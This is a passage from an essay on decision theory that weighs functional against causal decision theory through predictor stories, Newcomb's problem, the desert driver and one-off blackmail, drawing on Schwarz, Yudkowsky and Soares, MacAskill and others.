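Defenders reply that the critics confuse the order of events with what depends on what. The emperor opened the cage before the captive ran, but he opened it because the captive was going to run. If the emperor is 99% accurate both about people who would run and about people who would stand still, someone who really would stand still has a 99% chance of survival, because the cage nearly always stays shut. Someone who would run has about a 26% chance. Standing still would be the better policy even if the emperor were right only 58% of the time.

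Defenders also worry that others could exploit the critics' rule. If someone always treats what has already happened as settled, an opponent can control them just by making the right thing happen first. This is a good reason to want a reputation for refusing, but a weaker one if the captive will never be in such a position again and nobody else is watching.

The case for standing still depends on how the emperor gets 99% of his predictions right. Suppose that 99 out of every 100 captives who shout this threat are bluffing. An emperor who ignored their faces and always opened the cage would be right 99% of the time, but a captive who really meant it would gain nothing. The captive has a reason to stand still only if he thinks the emperor can pick out the few people who aren't bluffing. One defender admits that this would be a strange belief for a captive with a bear running towards him, since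 he would also have to think that people who felt as determined as he does nearly always ran.

Likewise, if the blackmailer's record is good only because nearly everyone pays, a policy of refusing wouldn't have changed her forecast.

### From nationality to simulation

The scale from predicting by nationality to running a full simulation comes from a pragmatic version of functional decision theory published in 2026. In this version, a person looks for a connection between how they decide and the prediction, and asks whether they could gain by using it. They judge this from ordinary evidence, such as how the predictor works and its track record. If they find no such connection, they follow causal decision theory.

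According to the theory, the right choice in Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works. Suppose that Scots usually take one box, English people usually take two, and the predictor looks only at nationality. Nobody can change their nationality by taking one box, so everyone should take both. A Scot who does so gets the best result, because the predictor has filled the opaque box and he also takes the extra $1,000.

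If the predictor is a shrewd judge of people, the theory usually recommends taking both boxes. Ideally the person would take one box only if the predictor could foresee it, but this is hard to convey to a stranger. A predictor who runs a full simulation makes the connection between choice and prediction much clearer, so the person should take one box. But if the person can tell whether they are inside the simulation, they should take one box if they are simulated and both if they are real.

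For blackmail, this suggests that the victim should pay a blackmailer who judges by nationality, refuse one who runs a faithful simulation, and usually pay one who relies on a good sense for people. The last case depends on how good that sense is. Resisting might be worthwhile if the blackmailer can notice real determination, but not if he notices only general nervousness.

The philosopher Will MacAskill objects to functional decision theory partly because a slight change in the predictor can suddenly reverse its advice. The pragmatic version accepts this and treats the change as the point where a connection becomes useful. This answer is reasonable when the predictors clearly differ. A psychologist who reads faces and a sociologist who knows only people's ages and addresses may both be right 75% of the time, but only the psychologist's forecast could respond to a change of mind. The answer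 is less helpful to a victim who doesn't know how much the blackmailer's forecast relied on the victim's face and how much on his address.

### Is it too late to refuse?

Schwarz's objection to functional decision theory concerns what a victim should do after a blackmailer has threatened him. He imagines someone who can keep a ruinous secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim is certain never to be in a similar situation again, so refusing wouldn't deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks it is obvious that the victim should pay. People who refuse may attract fewer threats, but "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that this isn't much of an argument, because neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

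A reader of Schwarz's post pointed out that functional decision theory doesn't always recommend refusing in such cases. If the blackmailer sometimes threatens people who would refuse, the right policy depends on how often she does so and how much she demands. Suppose she demands $1, ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, and she mispredicts 1% of the people who would pay and 1% of those who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs $1,000 on average and a policy of paying costs 99 cents, so both theories recommend paying. They disagree only if she is wrong less than about once in 100,000 times. Schwarz replied, correctly, that his objection needs only one case in which she is reliable enough, but a blackmailer who goes by trembling hands is far less reliable than that.

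Yudkowsky and Soares use another story about a predictor who reads people to defend judging policies. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift into the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. A causal decision theorist would gain nothing by paying once in the city. The driver sees this and leaves them in the desert. A functional decision theorist would pay, and so usually gets the lift.

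Many people agree that the traveller should pay the driver, although the danger has passed by then. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same people should take only one box when both boxes are transparent and full, because the two problems have the same structure. They suspect that morality influences the judgement about the traveller, since refusing to pay would betray the driver who saved the traveller's life. This weakens the story as support for refusing blackmail. A victim owes the blackmailer nothing, so someone who would pay the driver out of gratitude or honesty can pay the blackmailer too without being inconsistent.

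Their main argument is about results. They say everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed functional decision theory, because she would get more of what she wanted. It would be strange if the correct theory of rational choice were one that parents should hide from their children.

Schwarz replies that who does better depends on how one measures success. Functional decision theorists may do better over a lifetime because they face fewer threats, but among people already facing a threat, those who pay do better. He also points out that someone could punish people for being functional decision theorists, who would then do worse. Yudkowsky and Soares would call that unfair, since it punishes people for how they decide and not for what they are likely to do. A blackmailer who threatens only likely payers is fair in this sense, because she doesn't care which theory leads them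 to pay.

Nicolas Macé, who writes about bargaining, uses game theory to describe a perfect predictor as a player who sees the other player's move and then makes the best reply. On this view, the victim's policy is in effect the first move, even though he announces it last, and a policy of refusing makes the threat unprofitable. But this works only if the blackmailer can see his policy. If she has already decided to threaten everyone, his policy can't influence her, and refusing loses him $500 more than he needed to lose.

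Some of the disagreement may be about what "rational" means. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what decision theory is for. If he is right, one can consistently praise the policy of refusing and still recommend paying, as Bentham's Bulldog does. But a victim who accepts both judgments still has to decide whether to pay.

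Schwarz suggests that a victim could get the benefits of refusing without functional decision theory by having different desires. If he is so proud that giving in would feel like losing another $600, paying is as bad for him as losing $1,600, while exposure is as bad as losing $1,500, so he would refuse even as a causal decision theorist. A critic objected that this changes the person's goals to make up for a bad way of pursuing them. But Schwarz's suggestion is probably closer to how people resist blackmail, and a blackmailer may find it easier to tell from someone's face that he is proud than to tell which decision theory he follows.
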